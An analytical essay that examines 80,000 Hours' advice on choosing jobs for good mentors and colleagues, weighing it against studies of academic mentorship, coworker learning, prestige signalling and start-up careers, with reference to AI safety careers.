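# Choosing jobs for colleagues and mentorship: 80,000 Hours' advice and its use in AI safety careers

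## What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that gives free advice on how to do good with a career. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to help others most. Since early 2025 it has concentrated on careers related to powerful AI. 80,000 Hours (2026) describes the work as explaining why and how to make advanced AI go well, and helping people into jobs where they can contribute. By early 2026 it had advised more than 7,500 people individually, and over 3,000 people had reported moving to a higher-impact path because of its advice. Such reports may overstate the effect of its advice. According to *Our mistakes*, the organisation's public list of its errors, the researcher Ajeya Cotra followed up some of the career changes it had claimed in 2018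 and estimated that it had overstated its effect by a factor of two.

Most of the advice is in a career guide by Benjamin Todd, the organisation's co-founder and president. A self-published book version from 2017 had about 60,000 readers. The May 2026 edition, published by Penguin and also free online, keeps the old structure and adds material on AI, according to Bella and 80000_Hours in *80,000 Hours is coming to bookstores in May* (2026).

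### Career capital and where colleagues come in

The advice about mentors and colleagues is based on career capital, a term Todd took from Cal Newport's book *So Good They Can't Ignore You*. The *Career capital* chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide defines it as anything a person builds up that will later help them do more good or get more satisfying work. The people someone works with affect nearly all of its five components.

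Skills and knowledge come first, because they are what a person has to offer. Todd thinks people learn most in a job that pushes them to improve and where mentors and colleagues give them plenty of feedback. Connections are the people someone meets through the job, who may later become collaborators, friends or mentors, or tell them about a vacancy. Credentials are evidence of ability that others can check, such as a law degree, a writer's blog, a programmer's public code, or a reference, which has to come from somebody who has seen the person's work.

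The fourth component is character, meaning traits such as integrity, humility and good judgement that make others willing to trust a person. Todd thinks the people around someone do much to shape their character, and advises readers to look at the character of their future colleagues before accepting a job. The last component is runway, which is how long a person could live comfortably with no income. Colleagues matter least for runway, though a job can encourage expensive habits.

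In the first edition of its book, 80,000 Hours (2017) listed four components and treated other people's influence on one's character as a reason to care about connections. Todd's 2021 article on the subject still listed four. By February 2024, 80,000 Hours had added character as a fifth, which strengthened the case for choosing a job by its people. A good team can now add to four of the five components, while a famous name on a CV directly adds only credentials.

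### The advice and how it changed

80,000 Hours states this advice most plainly in *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, part of the guide it used before May 2026. The article advises readers who want career capital to "prioritise working somewhere you'll get good mentoring and feedback", because it is hard to learn without good teaching or role models and because colleagues influence one's character. It also notes that culture varies a great deal between teams in the same organisation, so applicants need to research the team as well as the employer.

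80,000 Hours bases this advice on a fairly low view of new graduates' practical skills. Problems at university are well defined and have clear answers, whereas much of the difficulty at work is deciding what the problem is. A graduate probably can't run a weekly check-in meeting or read financial statements. So 80,000 Hours suggests that one of the most useful things to do after university is to join any high-performing, high-integrity team that will teach the general skill of getting things done.

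The 2026 version is sharper, recommending that people who don't yet know where they want to end up go wherever they would learn fastest. Todd writes that a random organisation with an amazing mentor and co-workers is usually better than a "fancy graduate school with a supervisor who hates students". This compares the best kind of mentor with the worst kind of supervisor. Most people with two offers face a closer choice, such as between a very good manager at an unknown firm and a distracted but decent one at a famous institution. The example shows that a famous name can't make up for a dreadful supervisor, but not how much prestige a person should give up for a modest improvement in mentoring.

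Elsewhere, the guide still gives weight to credentials. In 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, another 2026 chapter, Todd tells prospective graduate students to consider both the department's reputation and their supervisor's mentorship. His example is the physicist J. J. Thomson, seven of whose students, about one in twenty, won Nobel prizes. But Thomson's students also had an eminent department, the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, so the example doesn't separate the effects of supervisor and department. In the older guide, 80,000 Hours is more specific, saying that a supervisor's reputation affects a student's prospects within academia, while a well-known university helps more outside it, for instance in policy.

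Todd lists a good learning environment as only one of four ingredients of expertise, along with talent, years of practice and being in the right place at the right time. Together, these passages support a rule of thumb that job seekers should look closely at who will teach them and not choose an employer on its brand name alone. They are not a formal ranking of mentorship above everything else.

In its 2017 book, 80,000 Hours already recommended "any work with a great mentor or team", alongside organisations or people with a reputation for high performance, such as top consultancies and technology firms. The book mainly emphasised "flexible" career capital, which is useful in many kinds of job, and gave marketing and management as examples, in contrast to expertise in Kenyan microfinance. 80,000 Hours argued that job markets change, people's interests change more than they expect, and the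 most pressing problems of the future may be ones that few people have heard of yet. Consulting fitted this advice well because the firms train their recruits, surround them with productive people and have names that employers in almost every sector recognise. But 80,000 Hours was already warning readers not to equate career capital with formal credentials or prestige.

Many readers remembered the advice about consulting but missed the warning. In its review of 2017, 80,000 Hours reported that some of its most engaged users were focusing on consulting, software engineering and technology start-ups, which it thought were rarely the best early options for people committed to its priority problems. It blamed itself for emphasising flexibility too much and the career capital those problems require too little. Correcting the guide took longer, with two major articles on the subject still in draft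 a year later. The organisation conceded then that it should have put a warning on the old page a year earlier.

By February 2024, 80,000 Hours had the opposite worry. It wrote in *Our new series on building skills* that many readers were underrating career capital and chasing immediate impact, and it summarised its advice as "build useful skills". The 2026 guide warns against both errors and replaces the earlier emphasis on flexibility with one on efficiency. It advises readers to ask people a few steps ahead of them which move would advance them fastest, and to expect that it often won't be consulting, finance, law or another degree. One of Todd's examples is Rashida Polk, a nurse of eight years who entered technology policy through a fellowship and was working on congressional committee hearings in under two years.

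80,000 Hours therefore kept recommending good mentors through each revision, but its case for prestigious general-purpose employers became much weaker, because flexibility had been a large part of that case.

### When a year of learning pays

Learning can take time away from useful work. Suppose someone could start at a charity today or first spend two years at Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm. 80,000 Hours endorses the detour only if it leads to a significantly more senior job at the charity. To judge that, the person has to estimate how much more career capital they would gain from the detour than from the direct route, and how many years they expect to be able to use it. That time horizon is shorter for older people and for anyone who thinks AI will transform the world within a few years and close off the opportunities they were preparing for.

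Todd gives an example with a horizon of five years. A person spends one year learning and is 30% more productive for the remaining four. If a normal year's output is one unit, starting work at once yields 5 units. Learning first yields nothing in the first year and 1.3 units in each of the next four, for a total of 5.2, or 4% more.

The general condition follows directly. With a horizon of T years, one year without output and a proportional gain of g in every later year, learning first wins if

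(1 + g)(T − 1) > T, that is, if g > 1/(T − 1).

The table gives the gain, d/(T − d), that a person would need to break even after a delay of d years.

| Time horizon | One year without output | Two years without output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50% | 200% |
| 5 years | 25% | 67% |
| 10 years | 11% | 25% |
| 20 years | 5% | 11% |

Few people know their horizon. In a footnote, Todd suggests working through several scenarios, such as AI arriving soon or late, and averaging them. Averaging works in this simple model because the net benefit of a one-year delay, gT − (1 + g), rises linearly with T. Someone who thinks a 3-year and a 15-year horizon are equally likely can use 9 years. At a 30% gain, the delay would leave them 0.4 units worse off in the short scenario and 3.2 better off in the long one, an average benefit of 1.4. A real chance of a long horizon can therefore justify the delay even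 for someone who is worried about a short one.

The calculation assumes that the learner produces nothing of value in the meantime. If they produce half a normal year's output, the hurdle at five years drops from 25% to 12.5%. A junior employee with a good manager may give up almost no output, since they learn while working. The calculation therefore applies mainly to degrees, courses and detours, and much less to a choice between two jobs that are equally useful now, where any extra learning is a pure gain.

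The opposite error is to forget that people who start work at once also improve. The 30% has to be a gain over what the same person would have become after a year in the job. 80,000 Hours admits that its own impact evaluations failed to account properly for the career capital people would have gained anyway. US labour statistics in the 2026 guide give some idea of how much young workers improve. Among people with bachelor's degrees, earnings grew by 9.2% a year between the ages of 18 and 24, though earnings are only a rough proxy for usefulness.

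Another risk is that a person who takes a corporate job for its training may never come back, because they get used to the salary or lose interest in the original plan. The older guide cites informal polls suggesting that the annual risk of giving up on social impact may be quite high. In Todd's example, an extra 4% chance of dropping out would cancel the benefit of the year. He recommends staying in touch with the field through conferences, volunteering or donating 1% of income.

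Finally, some years of a career matter more than others. Todd observes that people who build movements get compounding returns, which favours starting early. In AI alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), he says the total work done before AI matches human abilities in all areas matters most. He also expects the most consequential moments to come when companies deploy truly advanced systems or governments sign key treaties. Someone who will be much more useful at such a moment has a reason to prepare for it, which they would miss if they weighted all years equally.

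The median US doctorate takes 5.7 years from the start of the programme, according to figures that 80,000 Hours cites. If a doctorate doubled a person's output, but they produced nothing useful while studying, they would need a horizon of more than 11.4 years to produce more in total than they would have without it. Yet 80,000 Hours held in 2024 that whether to do a PhD in machine learning doesn't depend much on when one expects transformative AI. That is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic unless the doctoral research is itself valuable or the gain is far larger than a doubling. The 2026 guide gives timing more weight, saying that a much shorter horizon calls for a much stronger case for delay.

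### Career capital for what?

All these calculations treat career capital as a single quantity. Adekoya, Tan and B. object to this in a 2022 critique. They accept career capital as one consideration among several, but warn against treating it as a "catch-all answer" to career decisions. Unlike money, which can buy almost anything, career capital is hard to convert, because skills, contacts, credentials and savings are different kinds of thing and each gives access to particular opportunities. Adekoya and colleagues found no common unit for comparing a job that offers more immediate impact with one that offers more career capital, and invited readers to suggest one. They conclude that people should ask which opportunities a specific skill or contact would give them access to.

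This seems right, and it limits what anyone can conclude about mentors in general. Someone who wants to argue cases in court is better off earning a law degree under indifferent teachers than working under a superb mentor in a marketing department.

The 2026 guide's warning against "waiting too long to have an impact" is a partial reply. 80,000 Hours advises readers to work out what their chosen problem most needs, build career capital with that in mind, and take the useful job whenever it offers about as much career capital as the alternative. Todd argues that the useful job sometimes builds more. He thinks the concept of career capital might have led him into investing if he had known it as a student, and that he learned more and met more interesting people by co-founding 80,000 Hours. Because his project succeeded, his experience shows that the direct route can work, but it is little evidence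 of how often it does.

The reply works best for readers who already know where they want to end up. 80,000 Hours tells the others to maximise their rate of learning, but learning has no common unit either. The comparison between the amazing mentor and the fancy graduate school is part of this advice. The best defence of it is that much of what a good manager teaches a beginner, such as how to choose what to work on and finish it, is useful almost anywhere. This defence holds only if mentors make a real difference to how fast people learn. Todd's main evidence that they do is the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson's finding that almost every expert had a great mentor.

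## What mentors and colleagues contribute

Ericsson's finding can't show that mentors make a difference, because it has no comparison group. *The Making of an Expert* (Harvard Business Review, 2007), which Ericsson co-wrote, describes some of the evidence behind it. In a 1985 book, Benjamin Bloom, a professor of education at the University of Chicago, looked back at the childhoods of 120 people who had won international competitions or awards in fields from music to neurology. All of them had practised intensively, studied with devoted teachers and had enthusiastic support from their families. But Bloom studied only people who had succeeded. To know what the teachers added, he would also have needed to count the children who had devoted teachers and never won anything. And since the winners all had practice, teachers and family support, their histories can't show which of these mattered.

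Findings about musicians may also not apply to office work. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours mentions a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which deliberate practice explained only a small part of the differences in performance in education and the professions. Ericsson replied that few people in those fields practise deliberately at all.

### How people learn from others

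A beginner will still probably learn faster from other people than alone, partly because other people can give feedback. Someone drafting a briefing paper may spend days polishing sentences when the paper answers the wrong question. An experienced reader can spot this in ten minutes, and the writer can fix it in the next draft.

Other skills are hard to put into words, such as knowing when to give up on a failing experiment or how thoroughly to check a result before showing it to anyone. People pick these up by watching someone who has them. Brian Uzzi, who studies scientific careers at Northwestern University, thinks mentors are valuable because they pass on this unwritten knowledge. He told Kellogg Insight, a magazine of the university's business school, that mentors pass it on best face to face, and he worried that remote work during the pandemic would hurt mentees' careers.

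Mentors also help people choose problems. A beginner can spend a year of careful work on a question that is hopeless or already answered, and someone who knows the field can often tell them so at the start. This help depends on the field having some accumulated expertise. 80,000 Hours points out that brand-new fields have little, which lets newcomers reach the forefront quickly. But mentors in those fields probably also have less to pass on.

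One person rarely supplies all of this. In *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success*, Setiono, Ho and Lambert (2026) studied researchers with career development awards from the US National Institutes of Health. Research mentors were associated with publications and grants, while help with careers and morale came more often from others, such as coaches and sponsors. The mentees reported these outcomes themselves, so the study is better evidence of who helps with what than of how much their help achieves.

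### Good mentors or good students?

The main difficulty in measuring a mentor's effect is selection. Good mentors can pick the best from more applicants, and ambitious students look for good mentors. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* reports that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates and found that most had been quite selective in choosing their academic mentor. Many had worked under another laureate, generally before either had won the prize. So J. J. Thomson's seven prizewinning students may already have been exceptional when they arrived.

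Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to get round this by matching mentors. They used records of about 37,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who published between 1960 and 2017. They matched each mentor who would later win a scientific prize with others who looked the same on 11 attributes, including discipline, gender, university rank, papers, citations and number of students, in each year until the first prize. If prospective students couldn't tell these mentors apart, similar students should have gone to each of them. Ma and colleagues then compared the students' careers, including a future winner's students only if they had graduated before the prize.

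In the raw data, the future winners' students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. In regressions on the matched groups, with further controls, the ratios fell to 2.1 for prizes and 1.4 for the academy. The ratio was 1.5 for becoming a "superstar", which meant having a prize, academy membership and citations in the top quarter of their field. The abstract reports a two- to fourfold increase, but the regression ratio for prizes is at the bottom of that range and the other two are below it.

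The two sets of students look alike at the start. They got first jobs at universities of almost identical rank, and for about ten years the future winners' students had fewer citations, 28 a year against 37. The future winners' students later overtook the others, which would fit a mentor having taught them to attempt harder or more original work.

Even so, Ma and colleagues could match only on recorded characteristics. A perceptive student who had heard both professors lecture might have noticed which one had the better ideas. Prizes also depend partly on who nominates whom, and a mentor who has since won one is well placed to help. Ma and colleagues estimate that 74% of the effect on academy membership came through the student's own prizes, so some of the advantage may come from earlier recognition leading to more. A doubled chance of a prize is therefore probably too high an estimate of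 the effect of the mentor's teaching.

Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, asked whether doctoral or postdoctoral mentors matter more. They studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly in neuroscience, who had one mentor for their doctorate and another as a postdoctoral researcher, a temporary post that usually comes before a permanent one. They counted trainees as continuing in academia if they later trained at least one person, and 60% never did.

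The postdoctoral mentor's record predicted whether a trainee would continue better than the doctoral supervisor's did. For each extra person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade, the trainee's odds of continuing rose by 8.9%. Trainees also did better when their two mentors worked on different topics and their own papers drew on both. Liénard and colleagues checked whether the pattern came from people moving to a more successful mentor or a more thriving subfield, and found no sign of either. They couldn't rule out that successful postdoctoral mentors simply hire better people. Because everyone in the sample had already found a postdoctoral post, the study also couldn't measure any help that doctoral supervisors gave in getting one. The safest conclusion is that a good mentor is still worth having several years into a career.

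The findings on how closely to work with a mentor seem to conflict, but they cover different periods of a career. Ma and colleagues measured the share of papers written with the mentor over a whole career, and found that students did best when they studied different topics from their mentor and wrote few of their papers together. The odds of winning a prize were almost four-fifths lower for students who wrote all their papers with the mentor than for those who wrote none with them (a difference of 1.5 in log odds). Liénard and colleagues counted papers from the training years, and found that writing papers with the doctoral mentor was associated with training more people later. Both results fit someone who works closely with a mentor at first and then goes their own way.

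### Big groups and small groups

Famous mentors often have many students and little time. In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) compared mentees from big and small groups, using records of 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They defined a mentee's group as everyone who graduated under the same mentor within five years before or after them. They classed the quarter of each year's graduates with the largest groups as big-group mentees, and the quarter with the smallest as small-group mentees. They defined "survival" as training at least one person in the 25 years after graduating.

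By the 1990s, the survival rate was 30 to 40% lower for mentees from big groups than for those from small groups. Among all mentees, those from small groups also had more citations a year and went on to train more people, except in chemistry, where mentees from big groups trained more. Among survivors alone, those from big groups did better on both measures.

An invented example shows how both can be true.

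| | Small groups | Big groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mentees who start | 100 | 100 |
| Mentees who stay in research | 60 | 40 |
| Citations a year for each who stays | 10 | 12 |
| Citations a year for each who leaves | 1 | 1 |
| Average over all 100 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

Researchers from big groups who stayed in academia get two more citations a year than those from small groups, but too few of them stayed to make up for the people who left.

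Mentees from big groups who stay in academia may not have learned more than those from small groups. If both kinds of group took in equally able people and the least productive left first, those remaining from big groups would be more productive on average even with identical training, because big groups lose more people. The main pattern held when Xing and colleagues matched mentees on their early publications and their mentors' records, but publications don't capture everything that makes someone stay.

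Xing and colleagues think the explanation is how much attention mentees get from their mentor. In big groups, mentees who survived had written more papers with their mentor during training than those who dropped out, while small groups showed no noticeable difference. More productive mentors also had fewer surviving mentees. Their explanation is plausible, though busy mentors may also choose to write with the students who already look most promising. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (2010) provides some support from mathematics, where it found that protégés of mentors with few students went on to train 37% more people than expected.

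Liénard and colleagues, by contrast, found that trainees of prolific mentors were more likely to continue. The most likely explanation for the difference is that their sample left out everyone who gave up before a postdoctoral post, and most of the losses in big groups may come before then. Their advice that students look at a prospective mentor's training record is good if the record includes the people who left, whom a list of distinguished alumni will omit. Some of those people will have left for work they preferred, which Xing and colleagues could not count as a success.

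### The dismissals of 1933

The best causal evidence comes from an event that neither students nor professors chose. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which at the time included most professors. By the end of 1934, 41 of the 224 mathematics professors at German universities had lost their posts. They were among the best, accounting for 47% of the profession's output weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while Hamburg and Munich lost none.

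In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) compared doctoral students in the departments that lost professors with students in those that didn't. His sample was all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors. A one-standard-deviation increase in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points (the average was 24%). It also raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points (the average was 19%) and lifetime citations by 6.3 (the average was 11).

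These effects are large and hard to explain by talented students choosing good departments. Even the 1938 graduates had entered university in 1930 on average, before anyone could have foreseen which departments would suffer. The upheaval itself may have caused some of the harm, since students whose supervisors fled the country lost their guidance halfway through a thesis. But departments like Aachen help to separate the effect of good teachers from that of disruption. Aachen dismissed three of its seven professors, and the average quality of its faculty rose because those three were less cited than the colleagues who stayed.

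The dismissals also help separate the effect of prestige from that of people, because Göttingen kept its name when it lost its mathematicians. Its reputation must have suffered too, so the case doesn't fully separate the two, but it suggests that much of what students gain from a great department depends on the people in it. Waldinger's measure covers the whole department, not just the supervisor, but according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), students of highly cited supervisors suffered most.

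By contrast, Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, found no sign that established physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts became less productive when they lost good colleagues in their own department, even outstanding ones. But in an earlier version of the paper, Waldinger (2009) estimated that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The whole effect came from losing coauthors with whom the scientist had written in the previous four years.

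In a summary of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger argues that young researchers depend on their department because they don't yet belong to a professional network outside it. Professors often wrote to collaborators in other cities. This suggests that a job seeker gains little from having brilliant people nearby unless they will work together.

### Colleagues in ordinary jobs

Most people don't work in universities, and their colleagues may affect them without teaching them anything. Economists have found that supermarket cashiers work faster next to a fast colleague, but that effect might vanish when the colleague goes home. Colleagues add to someone's career capital only if the person keeps some benefit after leaving the job.

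Jarosch, Oberfield and Rossi-Hansberg (2021), in *Learning from Coworkers*, looked for this in German social security records from 1999 to 2009, which covered every worker at a sample of workplaces. They treated people in the same workplace and occupation as a team, and estimated

log *w*(t + h) = α + β log *p*(t) + γ log *w*(t) + controls,

where *w* is a worker's wage, *p* is the average wage of the rest of the team and *h* is the number of years ahead. The controls include age, time in the job, education and occupation. The coefficient β therefore compares similar people on the same pay today whose colleagues earn different amounts.

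The coefficient was 0.068 after one year and 0.21 after ten. Someone whose colleagues earn 10% more can expect a wage about 0.7% higher next year and 2% higher in ten years. Jarosch et al. say that doubling colleagues' pay raises a person's wage by 21% after ten years, but the coefficient relates logarithms, so the implied gain is about 16%.

The details suggest that workers learn from their colleagues. Colleagues who earn more than the worker matter three to five times as much as those who earn less, and colleagues in the same occupation matter more than others. Managers have no special role, since their wages predict growth about as well as those of ordinary workers. This counts against advice that concentrates on finding one great boss. The effect is also far larger for the young. A 10% rise in the pay of better-paid colleagues goes with a wage three years later that is about 3% higher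 for the youngest tenth of workers and about 0.1% higher for the oldest tenth.

This may be why Waldinger found no effect among professors. Both sets of results suggest that people gain most from those around them early in their careers, which is when 80,000 Hours tells them to look for good colleagues.

An employer might also pay people little at first and more later to keep them from leaving, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. To test this, Jarosch and colleagues looked at people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, spent time out of work and then joined another employer. The coefficient for better-paid colleagues after three years was 0.14, close to the 0.16 in the full sample, but with only about 5,500 observations, the plausible range runs from 0.04 to 0.24. Workers therefore seem to keep the gain when they change employers.

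Selection is harder to rule out. A firm full of highly paid people may be good at spotting recruits whose promise doesn't yet show in their wages, and those recruits would do well after a layoff too. Jarosch and colleagues found that their results barely changed when they allowed for fixed differences between teams, which makes selection less likely to be the full explanation. They accept that no set of checks can rule out every alternative.

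Their estimate of what the learning is worth needs more assumptions. In their model, people accept lower pay where they can learn more, so learning is part of their compensation. Jarosch, Oberfield and Rossi-Hansberg (2019) put it at 4 to 9% of the total in the working paper, and the published version gives the same range. If a job's pay and learning were together worth €50,000 a year, learning from colleagues would account for €2,000 to €4,500. This is an average over workers of all ages, and people under 40 learn faster, so a new graduate could reasonably give up more than this for a strong team. But the model assumes a perfectly competitive labour market in which wages reflect only knowledge and learning, and I doubt any real labour market is quite like that.

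Wages also don't measure how much good someone does. A talented team at an advertising agency might raise a junior colleague's future pay as much as a team working on malaria would. Citation and student counts have the same weakness, since researchers can cite each other heavily on questions of little use to anyone else. The studies are evidence that people become more capable, or at least more successful, around able colleagues, but whether that helps others depends on the work they go on to do.

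### Support and job satisfaction

Colleagues affect whether people like their work as well as how much they learn. 80,000 Hours' *More on What Really Matters for Finding a Job You Love* draws its evidence mainly from a 2007 meta-analysis by Stephen Humphrey, Jennifer Nahrgang and Frederick Morgeson, which pooled more than 250 studies. They defined social support as the opportunities a job gives people to get help and advice from supervisors and coworkers. It had a correlation of 0.36 with job satisfaction and 0.26 with motivation.

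A correlation of 0.36 means that differences in support are associated with about 13% of the variation in satisfaction. That is a meaningful share, but most of the variation is related to other things, and part of the correlation may arise because people who enjoy their jobs find their colleagues more helpful. 80,000 Hours concluded that being able to take problems to a manager may matter more than having a job that suits one's personality type. A supportive manager may not be a good teacher, so applicants who want both need to ask former team members about each.

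## What a prestigious employer adds

A famous employer can help someone's career even if they learn nothing there. Recruiters can't observe ability directly, so they rely on other organisations that have already tried to judge it. 80,000 Hours points out that recruiters know McKinsey, the consulting firm, has a tough selection process, but find a job at "Random.io" harder to evaluate. A famous employer also gives people a network of former colleagues, who spread across an industry and recommend each other for jobs. Its name also helps with people who aren't hiring, since a journalist or civil servant with no time to read a researcher's work may use the researcher's university as a rough guide to the quality of the work.

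Some invented numbers show how the signal works. Suppose one applicant in five is strong, and a famous firm hires 30% of the strong ones and 5% of the rest. Then 60% of its recruits are strong. A later employer comparing someone from the firm with an unknown applicant, and knowing nothing else about them, should give the first a 60% chance of being strong and the second a 20% chance. If both then pass two work tests, each of which 80% of strong applicants and 20% of the others pass, their chances rise to 96% and 80%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 16. Having worked for a famous employer therefore matters most for people with little other evidence of ability, though an unknown applicant may never get as far as the tests.

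Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, measured how much a prestigious employer helps a candidate at this early stage. They asked 72 employers who recruit at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 40 invented résumés each. Employers had a reason to answer honestly because their ratings were used to match them with real candidates. An internship at a prestigious firm raised a candidate's rating by about one point out of ten, as much as an extra 0.41 on their grade point average (out of 4). Adding an ordinary internship in the previous summer raised the rating about half as much, and a summer job such as waiting tables had no clear effect.

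Each internship had its own job title and description, so employers may have responded partly to the tasks. About a third of the employers were in finance and only 9% were non-profit or public interest organisations, which may care less about the same names. *College major, internship experience, and employment opportunities*, another experiment with invented applicants, found that internship experience raised the interview rate for business jobs by 14% and concluded that signalling was the most likely explanation.

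### A test for prestige-seeking

80,000 Hours suggests that people considering a job imagine they could never tell anyone they had done it. If they would no longer want the job, they are probably pursuing it for prestige rather than for the skills they would learn. This test works well for someone who expects the work to be dull and mostly looks forward to announcing the offer.

The test works badly for credentials that people need for their next step, such as the medical degree a doctor must disclose to practise. Someone who takes a tedious job at a well-known think tank to get an interview in government fails the test, even if their plan is good. A job can also pass the test without teaching anything, if it is pleasant or well paid.

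A follow-up question is whether you would want the job if only your future employers and collaborators could know about it. Someone who would take it then, but not in complete secrecy, wants a credential and should check that it will be useful. Someone who would still turn it down probably wants to impress friends and family. Todd makes the same distinction in the 80,000 Hours guide, writing that what matters is "impressing future employers, not your Dad". His parents haven't heard of the trading firm Jane Street, but people in finance respect it.

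One adviser in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* recommends taking the most impressive job available, but defines an impressive job as one that would impress sharp people who understood exactly what it involved. The adviser thinks recognisable companies matter less on a CV than skills, a strong network and people who will vouch for those skills.

### Small organisations and large ones

More than half of Harvard students go into consulting, finance, law or technology after graduating. 80,000 Hours doesn't think this is always a mistake, and says many people it has worked with learned a lot in such jobs and later moved to something more meaningful. But it now recommends considering smaller, growing, high-performing organisations first. Staff there learn a wide range of skills because they do whatever needs doing, and they can more easily see the effects of their work. Todd also thinks AI could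 easily replace standardised junior office jobs, which makes the traditional training at large firms a riskier choice.

Todd also argues that people get promoted faster. In a footnote, he imagines an organisation with one manager for every five junior employees, where managers stay nine years, juniors stay three and all promotions are internal. Over three years, a third of a management job opens up for each group of five juniors. If the organisation also doubles in size in that time, it needs one more manager per group, and Todd adds a 25% chance that the existing manager moves up a tier. The table also includes a middle case of 10% growth a year.

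| Growth | Openings from managers leaving | From growth | From managers moving up | Total | Chance for each junior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 7% (1 in 15) |
| 10% a year | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.66 | 13% |
| Doubles in three years | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.58 | 32% |

The 32% is probably too high. An organisation that doubles also hires five more juniors per group, and if they compete for the same openings on equal terms, the chance falls to 16%. Growing companies may also bring in experienced managers from outside. On the other hand, the advantage is large enough that an organisation that will either double or collapse, with no promotions if it collapses, needs only a 21% chance of doubling to match a static one. The calculation depends only on growth, so a large company that doubled in three years would offer the same odds.

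80,000 Hours admits that many small organisations are dysfunctional, "if not a total shambles". Small organisations also tend to offer less formal training, and some people 80,000 Hours has advised learned faster in the stability of a large organisation. Todd considers small nonprofits riskier than small companies, because a nonprofit can survive by telling donors a good story, while a company has to earn revenue.

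He argues that people who are good at spotting promising organisations can benefit from this variation, and gives the example of the hundredth employee at Dropbox, the file-storage company, who made $10 million. This was exceptional. 80,000 Hours' *Startup employees don't earn more* (2015) estimated that, on average, early employees of start-ups earn at most a little more than a junior engineer at Google.

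*Do Startup Employees Earn More in the Long Run?* (Sorenson, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) followed Danish workers for ten years after they changed jobs. People who joined a start-up before it had 50 employees earned 10 to 15% less over the decade than comparable workers, while those who joined one that had passed 50 earned 2 to 4% more. The early employees earned less because many lost their jobs when their firms failed, and because few moved on to large employers that paid better. This is some support for 80,000 Hours' emphasis on growing organisations, and a reason not to join an organisation merely because it is small.

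Evidence from Spain is less favourable to small employers. In *Career Consequences of Firm Heterogeneity for Young Workers*, Arellano-Bover (2020) estimated that starting at a firm twice as large raises lifetime income by about 9% (an elasticity of 0.12). Because large firms might just hire abler people, he used years and regions in which a few large firms happened to be hiring heavily, which gave young people entering work at those times and places a better chance of joining one, whatever their ability.

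The benefit lasted into later jobs, even for people who were unemployed after the first one, which suggests they had learned something. A year's experience at one of the largest firms also raised pay by about 2.5 percentage points more than a year elsewhere. But the lifetime estimate mostly reflects less educated people from less urban areas, and the typical small firm in Spain is probably not a fast-growing start-up. The estimate is therefore little help to a graduate choosing between McKinsey and a promising company of 60 people.

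In a 2021 paper with Fernando Saltiel, Arellano-Bover found that workers learn much more at some firms than at others, but that a firm's observable characteristics only mildly predict how much its workers learn. If the same is true of reputation, applicants can't reliably infer good training from a well-known name or a small headcount.

### PayPal and the Church Lab

80,000 Hours also advises readers to look for where the most talented people are heading, whatever the organisation's size or reputation. Its two examples are the payments company PayPal and the Harvard laboratory of the geneticist George Church. By August 2025, former PayPal employees had founded 372 organisations, which had raised $130.7 billion in total. Church's laboratory has produced more than 40 biotechnology companies.

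These examples have the same weakness as Bloom's study of prizewinners, since Todd chose both groups because they did so well. Someone choosing a job in 1999 would also have had to pick PayPal from many other start-ups full of clever people. The examples show that a talented group can stay useful to its members for decades, but not how to recognise one in advance. The German wage data are better evidence for choosing able colleagues, although they show a much smaller benefit.

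### Ngo's objection

In *The career and the community* (2019), Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, argued that people in effective altruism undervalued networks and credentials. 80,000 Hours had recently argued that the movement was short of people with specific skills, such as the ability to do great AI safety research. Ngo worried that readers would focus on skills and neglect the rest of their career capital. He thought people often gain influence through their career capital more broadly.

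Ngo's main example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. He was excited about it largely because its founder, Jason Matheny, and his team had excellent networks and credentials, knew how US politics works and were highly competent. He also thought much of the value of getting into Harvard or the start-up programme Y Combinator comes from the signal it sends and from access to networks and money. These advantages are hard to put into an explicit argument about how to do the most good, so Ngo reasoned that the more people rely on such arguments, the more likely they are to underrate them.

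Ngo also argued that new graduates feel social pressure to see jobs at effective altruism organisations as the best ones, because most of the people who give career advice in the movement work at them. He guessed that a new graduate takes between six months and two years to become a net benefit to an employer, and that the same person might be more than ten times as valuable after building a career elsewhere. He described many of his claims as unsubstantiated, and agreed that credentials are often overrated and that some people keep collecting career capital without ever using it.

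In its current guide, 80,000 Hours partly accepts this. It counts connections and credentials as career capital, and it advises readers to consult people a few steps ahead, which should stop them from dismissing useful credentials. But Ngo was also concerned about benefits that nobody can predict. Someone a few steps ahead can say which degree their employer required, but probably can't predict which former classmate will run a government agency in 15 years.

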